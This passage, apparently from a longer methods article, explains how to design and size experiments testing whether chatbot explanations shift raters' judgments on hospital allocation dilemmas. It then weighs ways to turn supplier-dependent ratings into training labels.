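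The two new cases can show what raters learned. In both, a dialysis machine goes to the patient with the better chance of survival. One case has a wide gap (70% and 20%), and the other is a near-tie (52% and 50%) in which the patient with the lower chance has waited much longer. Suppose the no-information group rates these decisions at 43 and 31, and model A's raters at 50 and 38. Model A's raters are 7 points more approving in each case but no more sensitive to the size of the gap, as if they had remembered the verdict without the reason for it. If the both-sides group gives 48 and 30, its ratings drop by 18 points between the cases, compared with 12 in the other two groups. This would be evidence of better judgment, provided that people on both sides had agreed beforehand that a near-tie in survival should matter.

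### Which explanations does each test remove?

Each row of the next table assumes that model A's effect has passed a test. "Ruled out" means ruled out as an explanation for the average result, apart from sampling error.

| Result | Instability and re-asking | Deference to a verdict | The supplier's own leaning | Wish to please | Shared bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger shift than with no information | Ruled out | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
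| Larger shift than with a bare recommendation | Ruled out | Weakened | Untouched | Weakened | Untouched |
| Same rating with model B | Untouched | Weakened | Ruled out | Weakened | Untouched |
| Same rating after both sides | Untouched | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Untouched |
| Shift remains in the disguised survey | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Weakened | Untouched |
| Sensible answers to new cases | Untouched | Weakened | Untouched | Weakened | Untouched |
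| Same rating with a very different supplier | Untouched | Untouched | Weakened | Untouched | Weakened |

In the invented results, model A passes the first two tests and fails the third and fourth. Its failure on the swap test confirms that the supplier's leaning changed the ratings.

The six groups do not test for shared bias. Testing for it would require another 480 raters who get their information from a source quite unlike a chatbot, such as a panel of nurses and patients. A researcher who can run only three groups should keep the no-information, model A and model B groups. The next group to add would be the one that gets a recommendation without reasons, because without it the researcher can't tell whether the reasons had any effect.

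### How many raters?

Suppose the smallest difference worth detecting is 5 points, ratings have a standard deviation of 25, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of a significant result in a 5% test. Then

raters per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 5² ≈ 392.

A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and adding the 0.84 raises the chance of reaching that threshold from 50% to 80%.

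First ratings make a smaller study possible, because they predict much of the variation in the second ratings. Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007), in *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance*, show that adjusting for a first measurement multiplies the required number by 1 − r², where r is its correlation with the second. With the 0.66 that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for moral dilemmas a week apart,

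392 × (1 − 0.66²) ≈ 221.

Subtracting each person's first rating from the second is simpler but less efficient. It multiplies the required sample size by 2 − 2r, which gives 267. If the correlation were only 0.5, even the more efficient method would need 294. Borm and colleagues add that researchers must choose the adjustment before seeing the data, since choosing it afterward can produce spurious results.

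Recruiting 480 raters allows for a stricter significance test and for dropout. Making five comparisons increases the chance of a false positive, so each is tested at the 1% level instead of 5%, which raises the number of raters needed from 221 to about 330. If 30% of raters skip the later survey, the study has to start with 330 / 0.7, or about 471. Rounding up to 480 gives each of the 24 similar cases exactly 20 raters per group.

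Haaland and colleagues recommend at least 700 people per group to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, or 1,000 if researchers expect 30% to drop out. That effect is 3.75 points on the hospital scale. Because the analysis can use each rater's first rating, 480 raters are enough to detect a slightly smaller effect in the first session, about 3.4 points in a 5% test. The effect will often be smaller by the later survey. In one experiment in their review, the weight people gave to an expert's recession forecast fell from 0.32 to 0.13 within two weeks. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many raters.

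### Interactions and claims of no difference

An interaction is a difference between two effects. For example, model A's reasons might move raters who prioritize saving lives more than raters who prioritize equal treatment. An interaction is harder to estimate than an average effect because it compares four group means instead of two, each based on half as many people. Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that this doubles the standard error. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, the study needs 4² = 16 times as many people to detect it with the same power.

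| Effect of the reasons on each kind of rater | Interaction | Raters needed per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 0 points | 10 | 221 |
| 7.5 and 2.5 points | 5 | About 880 |
| 6.25 and 3.75 points | 2.5 | About 3,500 |

With 480 raters per group, the study would detect the smallest of these interactions less than a fifth of the time. Gelman points out that the estimates it did detect would also tend to be too large. In a study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, an interaction half that size reaches significance about 10% of the time, and the significant estimates are on average more than three times too large. The researcher should report such interactions with their margins of error and not rely on them.

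The same arithmetic applies to a later experiment on whether disclosing model A's leaning shrinks its effect. According to Data Colada, if the disclosure removes 70% of an effect, the new study needs four times as many people in each group as the original. It also has four groups instead of two, so if the original had 100 people in total, the new study needs 800.

Equivalence tests need large groups too. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) bases their limits on the smallest effect of interest, and these limits usually have to be narrower than the effects a study is designed to detect. Saying that restating the case has "no effect" would mean little if it might account for most of the 5 points under study. With limits of 3 points, the researcher needs about 670 raters per group if the true difference is zero, and about 1,090 if it is 1 point. With 480 per group, the invented study had only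 about a 60% chance of supporting the claim, so it was somewhat lucky to do so.

### Why 24 more cases?

Adding raters makes the result for the bed case more precise, but it cannot show whether other cases would give the same result. Suppose model A's reasons add 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points from case to case, so that they add 10 in some cases and nothing in others. With four cases and 480 raters per group, the chance of detecting the average effect is about 44%. An unlimited number of raters would raise it only to about 52%. With 24 cases and still 480 raters per group, the chance is nearly 90%.

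This calculation treats the cases as a random sample of all similar cases, much as the raters are a sample of people. For the same reason, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that anyone repeating such a study draw new but comparable cases, and often more of them.

Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, disagrees about the purpose of choosing cases. He, Montealegre and Evangelidis argue that researchers should choose cases to make sure an effect has the cause they think it has, not to represent the cases they left out. For example, if the patient more likely to survive is also the younger one in every case, raters may be responding to age rather than the chance of survival. An average over cases can hide such problems, so their article *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* proposes selecting cases systematically and plotting the result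 for each one.

The hospital study can follow this advice by combining six scarce goods, a large or small difference in benefit, and a long or short wait, which makes 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 cases. Ages and other details should vary independently. But generalising still matters if a developer wants to use the findings to label thousands of other cases.

### When a training label depends on the supplier

Suppose the developer commissioned the study to get a label for the bed case, meaning a single score that a model will learn to give. The ratings were 55, 37 or 47, depending on the source of the information, and 42 among people who received none. The developer can keep the spread of ratings, mark the case as unsettled, use the unaided rating of 42, or discard the case.

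Keeping the spread preserves the most information. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* similarly records every verdict on a dilemma instead of only the majority's, but those verdicts differ because people disagree. Here, much of the spread comes from the two chatbots. If the developer pools all the ratings, the model being trained will learn model B's slant as though it were a moral view held by part of the public. Storing the supplier's name with each rating avoids this, but the developer then has to pay for several groups per case and find a training method that can use more than a single score.

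Marking the case as unsettled would teach the model to lay out both sides instead of giving a verdict, but it would also make the model noncommittal where people most want help. Suppliers could also abuse the rule, because a persuasive enough supplier could make almost any case look unsettled, including one about a hospital that saves its last bed for a doctor's cousin. Only suppliers that meet some standard of accuracy should count when deciding whether a case is unsettled.

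A rule for marking cases also needs many raters. If the developer marks every case in which A's and B's raters end more than 10 points apart, with 20 raters per group, the developer will wrongly mark about 9% of the cases in which the supplier makes no difference and miss half of those in which the true gap is exactly 10. Reducing the standard error of the gap to 2.5 points would take about 113 raters with each model, or 226,000 conversations for a thousand cases. The developer could instead use fewer conversations by studying a few dozen cases closely to learn which kinds depend on the supplier.

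The unaided rating of 42 is inexpensive to collect and free of both models' influence. This makes it attractive for training a successor to model A, which would otherwise learn from labels that its predecessor had shaped. But unaided raters may wrongly believe that the two patients have similar chances of survival, and the successor would then learn to repeat a judgment based on that mistake. It may be better to give raters a list of verified facts that both sides accept, with no chatbot and no verdict.

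Discarding the case takes the least effort at first. However, the cases that depend on the supplier are mostly the hard ones, so the remaining labels would agree well with one another, and the model would learn little from them about difficult choices. Users would still ask about such choices, and the model's answers would come from the rest of its training, where nobody had checked them against human judgment.

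Using the both-sides rating of 47 as a compromise would still make the result depend on which two advocates were chosen. The most sensible default is probably to store every rating with its supplier and treat the case as unsettled during training. If someone later finds a fact that both models left out, they can collect new ratings and compare them with the old ones, which would be impossible if the developer had kept only an average or discarded the case.
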